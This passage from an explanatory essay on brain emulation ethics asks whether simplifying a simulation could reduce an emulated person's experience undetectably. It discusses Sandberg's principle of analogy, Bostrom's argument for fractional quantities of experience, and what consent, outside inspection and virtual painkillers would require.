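To distinguish these two harms, she could agree to live in the same apartment for twenty weeks, ten with detailed scenery and ten with simplified scenery. She would rate her mood every week without being told which scenery she had. If she was unhappier in the simplified weeks, the scenery would probably be the cause. If she was equally unhappy in both, the cause might be her knowledge that she was in a simulation, or something else that stayed the same throughout.

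Her experience might also become poorer without her knowing, in which case her ratings might not change. Whether this would harm her depends on what makes a life go well. She has lost something if experience is valuable in itself, but not if only things she could notice or care about count. The size of any loss would depend on what is missing. Few people would much mind losing a faint colour that they weren't attending to, but it would be far worse to lose all enjoyment of music while still praising it. Losing all experience would completely defeat the purpose of someone who became an emulation in order to survive, though her friends might never know it had happened.

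### Treating an emulation like its original

The opposite mistake is to assume that an emulation feels nothing when it is suffering. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. As BioEdge explains it, we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail. Sandberg told Live Science that there is no easy way to prove that software suffers, so it is better to be cautious. He suggests giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving out the brain systems that produce pain.

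One objection is that if no program can be conscious, this caution would waste effort and might discourage scientists from replacing living laboratory animals with emulated ones. But giving a program virtual painkillers might take very little effort. It is also hard to decide when a model is too simple for the analogy to apply. Sandberg recalls realising that one small artificial network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked across the floor. He still thought a sufficiently complex network might deserve concern, but there is a very wide range of models between that and his small network.

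Another weakness of the principle is that, while it helps prevent people from ignoring experience that exists, it doesn't stop them from assuming that experience remains after a shortcut has removed it. Someone who treats an emulated woman as having everything the original had may never ask whether removing the colour from the edge of her vision took away part of her experience. A cautious simulator would therefore have to assume that she can suffer as the original could, but also that she might not enjoy everything the original enjoyed.

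### Less of the same experience

A person might also lose some quantity of experience while its quality stayed the same. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. And in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state would almost certainly occur somewhere anyway, nobody could ever cause any pain.

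Bostrom then imagines a computer running a conscious program. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, so that each half works independently. There are now two computers and, on his view, two streams of experience, though neither feels any different from before. An engineer who ran a complete second computer in step with the first as a backup might therefore double an emulated person's pain. Duplicating each component separately, and joining the two outputs again after every step, would not have this effect.

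Bostrom suggests that a computer with unreliable components could produce a fraction of an experience. Suppose each component gives the right output 99% of the time. A calculation with 1,000 operations would go right at every step about once in 23,000 attempts. On that run, the computer would go through the same states as a perfectly reliable one. If the components were completely random, Bostrom thinks the right sequence would be a coincidence and produce no experience. He finds it implausible that experience suddenly appears at some exact level of reliability in between.

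The experience can't gradually become less vivid either, because every state is exactly what it should be. Bostrom concludes that there can be a smaller quantity of the same experience, such as 0.85 of a stream. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3, it feels just as bad, but there is less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

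In that case, the quantity of Joe's experience could fall as chips replaced his neurons, while the uniforms still looked bright red to him. He wouldn't be failing to notice a change in how they looked, because there would be none. Bostrom thinks this undermines Chalmers's fading qualia argument, but he allows that the principle of organisational invariance might be true for other reasons.

Critics can object that an experience either happens or doesn't. Bostrom answers that a computer can change gradually from running a program to not running it, and that experience should change gradually too. But there might be a range in which it is indeterminate whether the program is running. Bostrom says fractional amounts of experience could then be a way of making our concept of a mind more precise. That would make them less useful for ethics, because choosing a more precise scale wouldn't show that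 a pain of 0.3 was less bad than a full one.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff rejected Bostrom's starting point, that two identical brains have two experiences. He imagined two such brains on an operating table, exchanging pieces until each had moved to the other's place, and argued that they shared a single experience all along. Bostrom replies that the story is just as consistent with two experiences throughout. Someone could also accept two experiences but deny that the reliability of a brain's components matters. If experience depends only on what actually happens, a run in which unreliable components happen to make no mistakes has the full experience.

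Bostrom's cases involve unreliable or partly divided hardware, not missing detail. Simplifying a simulated wall doesn't make the brain model's components less reliable, so his argument gives no reason to think it would reduce anyone's experience. His argument is more relevant to an engineer who wants to save money by using chips that make occasional errors.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* denies that the amount of suffering is a fact we could discover, like an object's mass. On this view, people partly choose what to count as suffering, though most feel obliged to treat two things alike if they differ only in trivial ways. If so, an emulated person would need to know which standard her simulator had chosen,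 because no test could show that it was the right one.

### What caution would require

Since some losses might be undetectable, the person who would suffer them should have a say in whether to take the risk. The original's consent before the scan isn't enough, because the emulation may change her mind, as Paul does. She should decide before anyone simplifies her brain model, since her satisfaction afterwards might result from the simplification. The simulator could save her earlier state in case she wanted to go back, but the restored version wouldn't remember anything that happened after the save.

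An emulated person might also have little power to refuse simplifications to their simulation. The philosopher Chomanski argues that emulations would be vulnerable, and that protecting them depends more on the design of institutions than on the ethics of individuals. One such institution could be an outside inspector with the authority to stop whoever runs the simulation from simplifying it without the person's consent.

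She could also have a control for adjusting the level of detail. It would help if her surroundings felt wrong, and might ease the distress of knowing about the shortcuts. It wouldn't help with a loss she couldn't notice, so it should start at a cautious setting. For vision, uniformly sharp pictures would be a precaution that added relatively little computation if her brain model needed far more than the pictures. Otherwise, a method that gave each cell in her retina the right signal would be better.

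A simulation should reproduce pain and bodily feelings more accurately than scenery, because errors in them could matter much more. A slightly wrong wall might never bother an emulated person, but a pain that continued after she let go of a hot pan would. But accuracy doesn't require making her suffer. If she wants a virtual painkiller, the safest kind would block the pain signals before they enter her brain model, so that the model receives the same input as from an uninjured hand. A painkiller that changed the brain model itself might only stop her from complaining, and tests based on what she says couldn't reveal whether she still felt pain.
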